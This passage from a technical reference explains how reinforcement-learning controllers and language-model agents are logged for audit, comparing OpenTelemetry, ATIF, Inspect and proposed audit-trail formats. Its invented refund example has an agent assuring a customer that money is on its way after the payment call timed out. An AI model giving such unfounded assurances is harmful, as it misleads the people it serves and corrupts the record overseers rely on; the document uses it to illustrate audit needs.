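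**Sensor calibration.** A temperature sensor that reads two degrees too low can cause a good policy to choose a bad fan speed. To determine whether the policy or the sensor was at fault, the auditor needs the raw reading, any software correction, and the date of the last calibration.

**Clock.** Sensors and controllers often have separate clocks. If the sensors' clock is five minutes behind and an analyst merges the two logs by time, each action will appear beside a reading taken five minutes later. With five-minute steps, the effect of every action would look like its cause. The record should include the time from each device and the last known difference between their clocks. A shared step number is better because it does not depend on clocks.

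### Why the action probability matters

If a log includes action probabilities, an auditor can often use it to estimate how a policy that never ran on the plant would have performed. Suppose a controller chooses between high and low fan speed, and picks high with probability 0.2. In ten logged decisions, it picked high twice, with a reward of 1 each time, and low eight times, with a reward of 0.5 each time, so the average reward was 0.6. The operator wants to know what the reward would have been if the controller had always picked high.

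The standard method is the inverse-propensity estimate:

V = (1/n) Σ [π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)] · r

Here n is the number of decisions, x the observation, a the action taken and r its reward. π_old(a|x) is the logged action probability, and π_new(a|x) is the probability that the new policy would have given to the same action. The fraction corrects for how often the old policy tried each action. "Always high" gives probability 1 to high and 0 to low, so each high decision has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each low decision a weight of 0:

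V = (1/10) × (5 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 8 × 0) = 1.0

The estimate for "always high" is 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the policy that ran. If the log had lacked the probability and an analyst had assumed a fair coin toss, each weight would have been 2. The estimate would then be 0.4 for "always high" and 0.8 for "always low", and the analyst would recommend the worse policy.

In this example, a simpler method also works, since the two high decisions average 1.0. It fails once the policy's preferences depend on conditions. Suppose that the controller picks high with probability 0.8 on hot days and 0.2 on mild days, and that high earns 0.5 on hot days and 1 on mild ones. Ten decisions of each kind would typically include eight highs on hot days and two on mild days, and the average reward of those ten highs is 0.6. "Always high" would in fact earn 0.75, because half of the days are mild. The estimate that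 uses the logged probabilities is correct:

V = (1/20) × (8 × 0.5/0.8 + 2 × 1/0.2) = 0.75

If the log doesn't include action probabilities, an analyst can sometimes recalculate them by re-running the stored policy, or estimate them from how often the controller chose each action in similar conditions. These estimates are reliable only if the log includes everything that influenced the choice.

Small samples make the estimate unstable. A controller that picks high with probability 0.2 has only about a 30% chance of picking it exactly twice in ten decisions. If it picked high three times, the estimate for "always high" would be 1.5, which is more than the maximum reward for a single decision. The formula is right on average, but rare actions have large weights, so the analyst needs many records for the errors to average out.

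If a safety filter can change the policy's requests, the executed action can have a different probability from the request. In the invented cooling record from the beginning of this reference, the policy requested 80% fan speed with probability 0.95, and the safety check reduced it to 75%. The probability that the fan ran at 75% is the sum of the probabilities of all requests that would result in 75% after the check, not 0.95. If the policy's only other option was 75%, the sum is 1. The log then contains no evidence about how the plant behaves at 80%, although the policy requested it almost every time.

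### Long runs and untried actions

The formula above treats each decision as separate, but a controller's decisions affect each other. A high fan speed now means cooler water in five minutes, and the controller then faces a different choice. To estimate how a new policy would perform over a whole run, the analyst has to multiply the ratios of all its steps:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Πₜ π_new(aₜ|xₜ) / π_old(aₜ|xₜ) ] · Gᵢ

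Here n is the number of runs, Gᵢ is the total reward of run i, and Π is the product of the ratios over the steps of that run. Modest differences between the two policies compound quickly. If the new policy gives each logged action a probability of 0.5 and the old policy gave it 0.4, each ratio is 1.25. Over 50 steps, these ratios multiply to a weight of about 70,000, while a 50-step run with ratios of 0.8 gets a weight of about 1/70,000. A single run can therefore determine the estimate, and the next batch of logs may produce a very different one.

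At one step every five minutes, 50 steps cover just over four hours of cooling. Analysts can limit the problem by studying shorter periods or capping the weights, but shorter periods miss delayed effects and caps bias the result. A complete set of action probabilities therefore lets an auditor test small changes to a controller's policy over short periods, but is rarely enough to judge a very different policy over a month.

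The method fails entirely for actions that the old policy never took. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same conditions, so its logged probabilities are all 1 and contain no information about the alternatives. If a controller always chose low, the formula would give "always high" a value of 0 because the log contains no high decisions. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller occasionally tried an action other than the one it ranked highest, but with about 100,000 candidates at each step, most alternatives can have had only a tiny chance of being selected.

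There is an exception when the log also shows what the untried action would have led to. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a project with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, to decide how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before giving up on it. The existing rule was deterministic, with a fixed wait of ten minutes. A log of ten-minute waits also shows which machines recovered after three minutes or seven, so the team could work out the result of every shorter wait. They estimated that a learned policy would save 19% of the wasted time. This advantage disappears once the learned policy is in use, because if it gives up on a machine after three minutes, the log won't show whether the machine would have recovered a minute later.

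### Logging faults in Microsoft's Decision Service

The Azure project used the Decision Service, a system that Agarwal and colleagues built at Microsoft Research for choices such as which news story to put at the top of a page. Each decision is separate, so there are no products of ratios to compute. The service logs each decision as (x, a, r, p), where x is the observation, a the action, r the reward and p the probability of the action. On the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site, the reward was a click, and the policy picked a story at random 33% of the time so that the log would contain evidence about every story. Such a log can be used to test many policies at once. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that testing a billion policies takes only as much data as 21 conventional trials in which each policy runs on a share of the visitors.

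All of this depends on accurate records, and the team found that ordinary software often corrupts them. To measure the effect, they trained a policy on 80% of a day of MSN data and tested it on the other 20%. They then introduced faults into the training data and compared the performance estimated from it with the performance on the test data. With correct data, the two agreed to within 5%.

| Fault | How the team simulated it | Discrepancy |
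|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | Overrode 10% of the actions and kept the old probabilities | 3.0 times |
| Decision recorded as part of the observation | Added a field that marked the chosen story | 8.7 times |
| Observation changed afterwards | Replaced the browsing history in 20% of entries with default values | 1.2 times |
| Part of the observation missing | Removed the users' demographic details | 2.4 times |
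| Some rewards arrive early | Moved clicks on the two most popular stories ahead of the rest | 1.3 times |

The sizes are for one news site on one day and would differ at a cooling plant. The causes are more general, and the team had met the first four in practice. The wrong probabilities arose because MSN's editors sometimes pinned a story during breaking news. A typical system then logged the editors' story with the probability of the story the policy had chosen. A safety filter that replaces a controller's action creates the same fault if the log has room for only one action.

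The largest discrepancy came from a field that revealed the decision before the policy had made it. The policy learned to rely on this field during training, but the field does not exist when the policy has to choose. An auditor can make a similar mistake if a log mixes information the controller had before it acted with information that arrived later. The auditor may then blame the controller for not using a reading that had not yet arrived.

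Changed observations are harder to notice. Some systems save space by storing a reference to a database entry instead of its contents. If another program updates that entry before anybody reads the log, the record points to a value that the policy never received. In a plant, this could happen if the log refers to a weather database whose owner later corrects the temperatures.

Agarwal and colleagues dealt with these faults by recording the observation, action and probability together at the moment of decision, before other software could interfere. The service uses each decision's key to attach the reward, which may arrive seconds to days later. It waits the same length of time for every reward, ten minutes at MSN, so that actions with quick results don't look better than actions with slow ones. If no reward has arrived by then, it enters a default. MSN received a new model every fiveminutes,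 so each record includes the identifier of the policy that made the choice.

The work moved beyond research, and Microsoft made the capabilities of Project Custom Decision, its cloud product for such decisions, part of a service called Personalizer.

### Controllers in working plants

There is less public evidence about learned controllers in physical plants. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that evidence from deployments lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. This conclusion is about results, but because few deployments are documented, there are probably also few production logs that an auditor could use as a model.

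Outsiders cannot always tell whether a well-known system uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that a learned policy chose the actions. The system may instead use predictive control, in which a model forecasts the plant's behaviour and a separate procedure picks the settings. An auditor should ask for action probabilities if a policy chooses at random, but a predictive system that always takes the best forecast has none worth recording, so its forecasts are the main evidence about each choice.

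The commercial cooling trials also show that an operator can sometimes do without logged action probabilities. The learned policy and the older program alternated, so the team could compare their energy use directly, provided that conditions such as the weather were similar for both. This comparison cannot be used to evaluate a policy that never ran, though logged probabilities might have made that possible.

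In the "shadow mode" that *LC-Opt* proposes for new deployments, the existing system stays in control, so every result in the log comes from its actions. If the new controller requests 80% fan speed and the existing one sets 60%, the water temperature five minutes later reflects the 60% setting. The log can show whether the new controller requests anything unsafe, but not whether it would have saved energy. Evidence about energy savings has to wait for the last stage of the rollout, when the new controller runs a non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

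Robotics has its own shared format, LeRobot, which Younis and colleagues describe as built around video from several cameras and the positions of a robot's joints. They rate it as only partly able to preserve what a researcher needs to recreate the conditions of a run. Minari also accepts logs from real robots, but real runs have no equivalent of the seed that makes a simulated run repeatable. In a warehouse, for example, nobody can return every box and passer-by to the same position. A robot's original sensor readings are therefore harder to replace than a simulator's, and there are also far more of them to keep because a robot may act many times a second.

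## How language-model agents are logged today

Most of what a language-model agent receives and produces is text, so its log has to hold messages, tool calls and errors of any length. Several open formats do this, each for a particular purpose. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common rules for monitoring software, has conventions for monitoring agents in service. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) comes from Harbor, a framework for running and testing agents, and is for debugging and for training models on past runs. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), records tests in its own log format. None of the three was originally designed for audit evidence, which has its own formats, but an auditor may well receive logs in one of them.

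### One run for comparison

In this invented run, a shop's agent deals with a complaint on 4 June.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A customer writes that the lamp in order 9107 arrived broken and asks for a refund |
| 10:00:02 | The model requests the tool "look_up_order" |
| 10:00:03 | The shop's database returns one lamp at €32 |
| 10:00:05 | The model requests the tool "issue_refund" for €32 |
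| 10:00:35 | The payment service has not replied, and the harness reports a timeout to the model |
| 10:00:37 | The agent tells the customer that the €32 is on its way |

The agent had no basis for its last message, because after a timeout the payment may or may not have gone through. If the customer later complains that no money arrived, an auditor will want to know that the refund call failed, how much it was for, and what the agent told the customer afterwards.

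### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's basic record is the span, which describes one operation. Each span after the first links to the span that started it, so the spans from one request form a tree called a trace. Engineers use the trace to find which operation made a request slow. A span stores the details of its operation in named fields, and OpenTelemetry's conventions standardize the names so that any monitoring product can read them. The names for generative AI begin with "gen_ai".

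OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define one operation for creating an agent and another, "invoke_agent", for running it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to a model, such as "chat", and the execution of a tool, "execute_tool". The example run would produce six spans:

| Span | Parent | Duration |
|---|---|---|
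| invoke_agent refund_agent | None | 37 seconds |
| chat M-2 | invoke_agent | 2 seconds |
| execute_tool look_up_order | invoke_agent | 1 second |
| chat M-2 | invoke_agent | 2 seconds |
| execute_tool issue_refund | invoke_agent | 30 seconds, error |
| chat M-2 | invoke_agent | 2 seconds |

With the default settings, the record of the failed refund would look roughly like this:

```
name                    execute_tool issue_refund
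trace                   7c1e
parent                  invoke_agent refund_agent
start                   10:00:05
end                     10:00:35
status                  error
gen_ai.operation.name   execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name        issue_refund
gen_ai.tool.call.id     call_2
error.type              timeout
```

An engineer can tell from this that the payment service is slow, but an auditor can tell only that a refund call failed after 30 seconds, not how much the refund was, which order it was for, or what assurance the agent then gave the customer.

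#### Why message content is opt-in

OpenTelemetry gives each field a requirement level. A tool span must record the name of its operation and, if the call failed, the class of error. The tool's name is only recommended. The arguments and result are opt-in, so the software leaves them out unless somebody turns them on. The customer's messages, the model's replies, the company's instructions and the definitions of available tools are also opt-in.

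OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving content out. Large texts are expensive to store, regulations may restrict them, and a company may want engineers to see performance data but not users' messages. A company that wants the content can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release. For a service with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. Its documentation lists a common format for these references as still to be done. An auditor who receives only the spans may therefore find references in the company's own format and need separate permission to read the content.

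Even with content capture turned on, the log may differ from what the model received. The logging software may let a company filter or shorten messages, and the company's upload code may change them before they reach the span. Companies can have good privacy reasons for both, but the conventions have no field to show that a message is incomplete.

Sampling also causes gaps. Monitoring teams often keep only some traces, since a fraction is enough to reveal a slow service. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that any upload of message content should happen whether or not sampling keeps the span, so an operator may have the text of a model call but not its span. An auditor looking for a particular refund needs to know the sampling rule before concluding anything from a missing span.

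#### Connecting spans to decisions

The default record also lacks a direct link between the model's decision and the refund. The second chat span and the refund span have the same parent, but the identifier "call_2" appears on the chat span only inside the model's output, which is recorded only on an opt-in basis. An auditor can match the two spans by their times in this run, but if several agents act at the same moment within one trace, the times may fit more than one model call.

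Some tool calls may have no span, because ordinary application code often runs the tools and automatic logging does not always cover it. OpenTelemetry therefore encourages developers to add those spans by hand. Other calls could appear twice, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* include separate rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools, and software that follows those rules may trace a call that is also traced elsewhere. An auditor who counts refund spans should first check for duplicates.

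The version fields are more helpful. One gives the name of the model the agent requested and another the name of the model that replied, so an auditor can see whether a provider substituted a different version. A third gives the agent's own version, which the software should fill in if known. The provider field is less reliable because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the logging software may have to infer which company ran the model.

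#### Fields that changed their names

The conventions have changed often enough to cause trouble for anyone reading old logs. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of fields, includes five that it has retired:

| Old field | Replacement |
|---|---|
| gen_ai.system | gen_ai.provider.name |
| gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens |
| gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens | gen_ai.usage.output_tokens |
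| gen_ai.prompt | None |
| gen_ai.completion | None |

When a field is renamed, its values can change too. The old provider field lists the company xAI as "xai", and the new one lists it as "x_ai". A search that uses only the new spelling would miss the old records without producing an error.

According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 introduced the new provider field and changed how chat history is recorded. Earlier versions stored each message as a separate event, and long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search and connect. Every later version up to 1.41 made further changes, including new fields for evaluation results and for the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning, and a rule that a tool span's name must include the tool's name.

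Both vocabularies are in use, as OpenTelemetry intended. Software that already followed version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep doing so until its user sets an option for the latest version, because a sudden change would break existing dashboards. One operator's archive can therefore contain both sets of names. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes teams that believe they are sending data in the version 1.37 format but are sending older or non-standard fields. He gives no figure for how common this is. An auditor can check for this by looking at the field names in the records instead of relying on the operator's description.

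#### Current status

The names may change again because the conventions are still a draft. Before the move described below, OpenTelemetry labelled all of its gen_ai fields "Development", while general fields such as error.type were already stable. Version numbers such as 1.41 cover all the OpenTelemetry conventions, so they don't show that the generative AI part is finished.

OpenTelemetry moved all its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026, with version 1.42.0, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). OpenTelemetry's own page *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page, and the current gen_ai fields in the old list all direct readers to the new repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, explains that the conventions can now be developed and versioned independently. He also reports that, as of 21 August, the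 new repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October mention no release either, but they are short and could easily have left one out. Since there is no sign of a stable release, an operator who claims to follow the OpenTelemetry standard for agents should be able to say which draft they follow.

### ATIF

Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes a JSON file that contains the complete history of a run. The file begins with the format version, a session ID, and the agent's name and version. Then it lists the steps of the run, each from the system, the user or the agent. An agent's step can contain a message, a reasoning trace, tool calls, the resulting observation, and metrics such as the number of tokens and their cost.

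The example run has four steps, one for the customer's request and one for each of the three model calls. The company's instructions would add a fifth if the file includes them. The step with the failed refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "step_id": 3,
  "timestamp": "2026-06-04T10:00:05Z",
  "source": "agent",
  "message": "I will refund the lamp.",
  "reasoning_content": "The lamp cost €32, which is below the limit.",
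  "tool_calls": [{
    "tool_call_id": "call_2",
    "function_name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"order": 9107, "amount_eur": 32}
  }],
  "observation": {"results": [{
    "source_call_id": "call_2",
    "content": "Error: no reply from payment service"
  }]},
  "metrics": {"prompt_tokens": 940, "completion_tokens": 60}
}
```

The auditor can now read the amount, the order and the failure, and the next step contains the unfounded assurance to the customer. But the failure is harder for software to find than in the OpenTelemetry span, because the error is ordinary text in the tool's result field. Anyone searching for failed calls has to guess how each tool words its errors. The step also has only one timestamp for both the request and the result, so the 30-second wait appears only as a gap before the next step, which a slow model could equally have caused.

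ATIF does not repeat the model's whole input at every step. If the harness shortened the history to save space, the model did not see all the earlier steps, but a reader of the log will naturally assume that it did. In a long run, an agent could then appear to ignore an instruction that was no longer in its input.

#### Version history and training data

Harbor's documentation describes five versions of the format, numbered 1.0 to 1.4. Version 1.1 added a field for extra information about the whole run, and version 1.2 allowed system steps to include observations. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 added optional fields for the token identifiers of the model's output and prompt, respectively. None of these changes renamed a field, so they cause less trouble for readers of old files than OpenTelemetry's changes do.

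The token identifiers are included because training requires the exact tokens that the model produced, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. An auditor with the model's token list can also use them to turn the stored prompt back into text and see exactly what the model received.

An ATIF file can also contain the logarithm of each output token's probability. In Harbor's example, three tokens have the values −0.1, −0.05 and −0.02. The probability of the whole sequence is

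p = exp(−0.1 − 0.05 − 0.02) = exp(−0.17) ≈ 0.84

This is usually the closest thing in an agent's record to a controller's action probability, but it is the probability of only one of the many wordings the model could have used to request the same €32 refund. It also becomes extremely small for long replies. If each of a reply's 500 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the whole text has a probability of 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion, even if the model would have issued the refund almost every time. Training programs avoid this problem by comparing the old and new models token by token. An auditor can better estimate how likely the refund was by running the agent many times on the same input.

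#### Nested agents and adoption

ATIF also covers agents that delegate work to other agents. The agent that receives the work has its own trajectory, and the observation in the first agent's step can refer to that trajectory. If the shop's agent had passed the refund to a separate payments agent, the auditor would need both trajectories to find the timeout.

Harbor lists six agents that produce ATIF files when they run in its framework: its own Terminus-2, OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Being on the list does not necessarily mean that an agent's makers have adopted the format. For OpenHands, Harbor's own code reads the agent's event files after the run and translates them into ATIF. The same agent may write something quite different when it runs outside Harbor.

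Translating a log after the run also affects what an auditor can conclude from it. OpenHands records running totals of tokens and cost, so Harbor's code subtracts each total from the next to get per-step figures. If the total is 520 input tokens after one model call and 1,120 after the next, the code assigns 600 to the second call. If the event file is missing a call, the code adds that call's tokens to the following step.

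Harbor provides a program that checks whether a file follows the format, including whether the steps are numbered consecutively from 1, every observation refers to a real tool call, and the times are in the right notation. Auditors can't use the numbering to detect entries lost before the translation, because a translator that numbers the entries it receives will produce an unbroken sequence. To check for omissions, they should also ask for the original event files.

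### Inspect

AISI built Inspect to test models, and each log file contains one evaluation. The file starts with the task, the model and its settings, the versions of the software packages, and normally the version of the evaluation's code. The main part is a set of samples, each of which is one attempt at one test item. A sample contains the input, the target answer, all the messages, the score and a list of timed events.

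To put the example run into Inspect, an evaluator would turn it into a test. A simulated payment service would always time out, and the target would be a reply that does not promise the money. The log would contain three model events and two tool events, along with others that mark the start of the sample and its score. The event for the refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "event": "tool",
  "timestamp": "2026-06-04T10:00:05+00:00",
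  "id": "call_2",
  "function": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order": 9107, "amount_eur": 32},
  "result": "",
  "error": {"type": "timeout", "message": "Command timed out"},
  "completed": "2026-06-04T10:00:35+00:00"
}
```

This record combines the strengths of the other two. The error has its own field and a fixed type, the event has a start and an end, and the arguments are recorded by default. Each model event also includes the messages the model received for that call, so the auditor does not have to reconstruct them from earlier steps. The log contains most of what Kirgis and colleagues ask evaluators to keep, because it covers the inputs, the execution and the grading.

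When an error is one that an agent might sensibly respond to, such as a timeout or a missing file, Inspect reports it to the model and lets the run continue. An unexpected fault in the test itself stops the sample, and Inspect records the error in the log. An auditor can therefore distinguish an agent's failure from a broken test, which matters because the two have opposite effects on how far to trust a score.

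Evaluators can also require a person or program to approve tool calls. The log then contains the decision and any explanation. If the approver changed the call, the log has both the original and the new version. Requested and executed actions are harder to tell apart in the other two formats. ATIF has only one field for tool calls. In OpenTelemetry, an auditor can compare the model's output with the arguments that reached the tool, but only if the operator turned on recording for both.

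The score in an Inspect log is worth checking separately because it may be much newer than the run. Evaluators can score a finished log again with a different grading program, which is useful when the first one had a bug.

Inspect's main limitation is that it records only evaluations. A shop that deploys its agent will usually run it in another harness, so there will be no Inspect log of the incident behind the customer's complaint. The test log could still show that the shop knew, or could have known, how its agent behaves after a timeout.

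### What each format keeps

In this table, "opt-in" means that the information is recorded only if the operator turns it on, and "optional" means that a valid file may omit it.

| Content | OpenTelemetry | ATIF | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request and agent's answer | Opt-in | Kept | Kept |
| Company's instructions | Opt-in | Optional | Kept |
| Reasoning trace | Opt-in, with the messages | Optional | Kept if the provider returns it |
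| Tool name | Recommended | Kept | Kept |
| Tool arguments | Opt-in | Kept | Kept |
| Tool result | Opt-in, for successful calls | Optional | Kept |
| Error in a tool call | Class of error | Text in the result | Type and message |
| Times | Start and end of each operation | One per step, optional | Start and end of each model and tool call |
| Versions | Model requested, model used and agent, if available | Agent; model optional | Model, task, packages and usually code |
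| Token probabilities | No field | Optional | Optional |
| Approval of an action | No field | No field | Kept if the evaluator requires approval |
| Score | Optional | No field | Kept |

The formats differ in content because they serve different purposes. A company that monitors a service has millions of runs, most of them uneventful, and its engineers want to know which ones were slow or failed. Storing the text of every run adds cost and legal risk. Training depends on the text, while the exact time of a tool's reply matters little. An evaluator has fewer runs, usually with invented customers, so storing everything is affordable and raises fewer privacy problems.

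### Three ideas of a step

The same run has six spans in OpenTelemetry, four or five steps in ATIF, and one sample with five model and tool events in Inspect. Each count is correct, but an auditor who compares "actions per run" across two companies could be comparing different units.

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, an operation that takes time, rather than the step, because monitoring is meant to find where time is spent and where errors start. An agent's choice to issue a refund and the refund itself are separate spans, since one runs in the model and the other in the payment service. To get a decision record in the sense used here, the auditor has to join the two.

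ATIF already puts the model's output and what came back in the same step, which suits a training program that learns from actions and their results. These steps resemble the step records for controllers, but "observation" has a different meaning. In RLDS, the observation is what the policy had before it acted, while in ATIF it is the result the agent received after acting. If an analyst merges the two kinds of log by field name, the agent will seem to have known the result of each tool call before making it. In the example, it would look as if the agent knew that the payment service was not replying and requested the refund anyway.

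In Inspect, the important unit is the whole sample, because an evaluation measures whether the attempt succeeded. The events inside the sample are recorded to explain the score. This works well for a test with a clear end, but an agent that runs for weeks has no natural sample, just as a cooling plant has no natural episode.

### What current logging captures and misses

Published research beyond these three formats shows a similar pattern. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on how agent logs are produced, organised and analysed. It covers 90 core studies, selected from 117 candidate papers dated 2023 to August 2026 and some recent additions. Sixteen of the 90 propose ways of producing logs.

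Wang and colleagues assess each of the sixteen approaches with ten yes-or-no questions. Three concern whether logging takes place across a whole run, at individual model and tool calls, or in the communication between agents and other components. Five concern whether the log contains the context of the run, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, or permissions. The last two concern whether the logging software sits inside the agent's program or intercepts traffic at its boundary.

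Most approaches record individual model and tool calls well and link them to the run they belong to, but they are less consistent when work passes between agents. The record has to show who handed each task to whom, as well as what each agent did. The assignments that agents exchanged during the July attack on Hugging Face are an example of such handoffs.

Logs commonly record inputs, outputs and measurements, but much less often record reasoning and permissions. Wang and colleagues cite only five approaches for the last two combined. They explain that software can observe a tool call directly, whereas somebody has to make the model's reasoning available and link each action to the permission behind it. If the log lacks this information, an analyst can only infer it later. Missing permission records are probably the more serious gap for an auditor, because reasoning traces are imperfect evidence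 even when they are logged, while there is a definite answer to who authorised a refund.

Most of the sixteen approaches work from inside the agent's program, where the full context is available. Wang and colleagues cite four that intercept activity at the program's boundary. One of them, AgentSight, uses small probes in the operating system to record the agent's traffic with its model and its actions on the computer, without changes to the agent's code. Another sends all requests from agents to outside tools through a shared gateway that records them. Logs from the boundary can include actions that the agent's software did not record, but they contain less about why the agent acted. In the refund example, a gateway would have recorded the €32 request and the missing reply, but not the customer's complaint or the final message.

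Only two of the cited approaches combine both kinds of evidence. With both, auditors could compare the two records and look for actions that appear in only one. The comparison would be most convincing if someone other than the operator ran the gateway.

These figures describe research proposals, and commercial products may do better or worse. The survey excludes industrial documentation that lacks technical and empirical detail, so it omits many of the tools that companies use. A "yes" in the comparison means that an approach records a kind of information, but not necessarily at every step. The gap in permissions also appears in widely available formats. OpenTelemetry and ATIF have no standard field for the approval of an action, so an operator who wants to record approvals has to invent a field, which an outside auditor may not recognise.

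## Formats designed as audit evidence

Several engineers and researchers have proposed formats for the information that engineering traces leave out. Suppose the invented shop's agent receives a claim for a broken lamp that cost €140. Company rules require a manager's consent above €100, so the agent obtains it and then passes the payment to a separate payments agent. An engineering trace would show the tool calls and how long each one took. An auditor also wants to know which agent acted and for whom, how the task passed between the agents, which rule applied, who consented, and whether the customer got the money.

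### The ethical black box for robots

The idea of a common record for investigators is older than language-model agents. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. This device would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could work out how and why a robot had caused an accident.

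In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots, which interact with people, for example in care homes. The draft covers sensor data, motor commands and control decisions, much the same contents as a controller's step record without the reward. The team offered the draft for discussion and hoped to publish further versions.

Winfield also chaired the group behind IEEE P7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, points out that P7001 sets graduated levels of transparency but does not define the data to store for each event. The standard therefore did not give the black box a common file format.

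### Agent Audit Trail

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format for agents built on language models. Its only author works at the company CyberSecAI. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

The IETF has not endorsed Sharif's draft. The public listing for the March 2026 version showed no working group and no responsible director, and according to a presentation in the IETF's archive, unadopted drafts have no IETF status. The current version dates from 19 August and expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif replaces it. Its "Standards Track" label indicates only the status Sharif intends for it.

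#### Mandatory fields and action classes

The March version has 11 mandatory fields and the August version has 12:

| Purpose | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|
| Place the record in its run | Record ID, run ("session") ID, time, ID of the previous record, fingerprint of the previous record |
| Identify the agent | Agent's identifier, software version, trust level |
| Describe the action | Action class, details, outcome, and (new in August) whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action |

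The outcome is one of five values: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. The details depend on the action class. In this table, a hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of content.

| Action class | Required details |
|---|---|
| tool_call | Tool's name; hash of the arguments |
| tool_response | Tool's name; hash of the response; ID of the matching call |
| decision | Kind of decision, such as "approve" |
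| delegation | The agent that receives the task and its trust level; hash of the task description |
| escalation | Reason; person or system that receives the request |
| error | Code, description and category; whether the agent can continue |
| lifecycle | Event, such as the start or end of a run |

Some of these rules address gaps that Wijk and colleagues found in OpenAI's transcripts. Every record needs a timestamp, and when an agent resumes after a crash, the software must add an error record that documents the gap.

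#### Trust levels

The trust level, a scale taken from another of Sharif's drafts, describes how thoroughly the agent's identity has been verified. An agent at L0 has no cryptographic identity, and one at L1 has a key that only the agent itself vouches for. At L2 an outside authority has confirmed the identity, and at L3 both parties to an interaction have verified each other. L4 adds continuous monitoring and checks for revoked identities.

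A high trust level is not evidence that the agent behaved well or that its log is true, since an agent with a fully verified identity can still pay the wrong amount. The levels' definitions don't measure autonomy either, although Sharif, when matching the format to EU law, says the levels document how autonomously the agent operated.

The level also affects who should write the log. At L0 and L1, the agent may record its own actions. From L2 upwards, Sharif recommends a separate component, such as a gateway, arguing that it has no incentive to omit or alter records. This argument is plausible only if an outsider runs the component.

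#### Records written before the action

Implementers pointed out that a log written entirely after the event could follow the March version and still give no evidence that anything had checked a payment before the money moved. Sharif then added the field for the time a record is written. The August version requires software to record a refused decision before the action would have run. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, software must also write one record before and another after any action that moves money, changes something outside the agent or delegates a task.

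This gives "success" two meanings. In a record written before the action, it means the agent had permission to go ahead, while in a record written afterwards it means the action worked. An auditor who counts successful payments has to count only the later records.

The field also depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. In Sharif's worked example, an agent transfers £500 after it checks a sanctions list. Sharif labels the record of that check as written before the check ran, yet the record includes the check's duration of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. This is probably a slip, but the validation steps in the draft would not catch it. They test whether refused decisions have the right label, but they cannot establish when the software wrote a record. An optional timestamp from an outside authority could help with that.

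#### What a valid log can leave out

The format forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores hashes instead, mainly for privacy. The record of the lamp payment would include the tool's name and a 64-character hash of its arguments. An auditor who obtains the arguments elsewhere can confirm that they match the hash, but cannot read the €140 from the record. An operator who wants to keep the text has to store it separately, in something like an ATIF file, and link it to the log by record ID. Sharif does not specify a format for this separate storage.

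The agent's identifier is mandatory, but the format has no standard field for the user on whose behalf the agent acts. A reference to the rule that governed a decision is optional. So is the field for human intervention, which can contain a pseudonym for the person, the reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. With most fields left out, a valid log of the €140 refund could look like this:

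```
1  lifecycle      session_start                             success
2  tool_call      look_up_order                             success
3  tool_response  look_up_order                             success
4  escalation     policy_requires_human, refund manager     escalated
5  delegation     payments agent                            success
6  lifecycle      session_end                               success
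```

The log records that the agent asked the manager and then had the money paid, but not that the manager agreed. As in Zhao's example of the external email, the auditor needs evidence of the approval itself.

### Linking records across organisations

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses on who asked for an action and how the request passed from agent to agent. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong, but can't determine that from any single company's log.

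One proposal is that the user's software, each agent and each outside service keep their own records. The request carries a shared identifier and identifies both whoever is acting and whoever they are acting for. Permissions can change during a run, for instance when a manager consents to a larger refund, so each change gets its own record.

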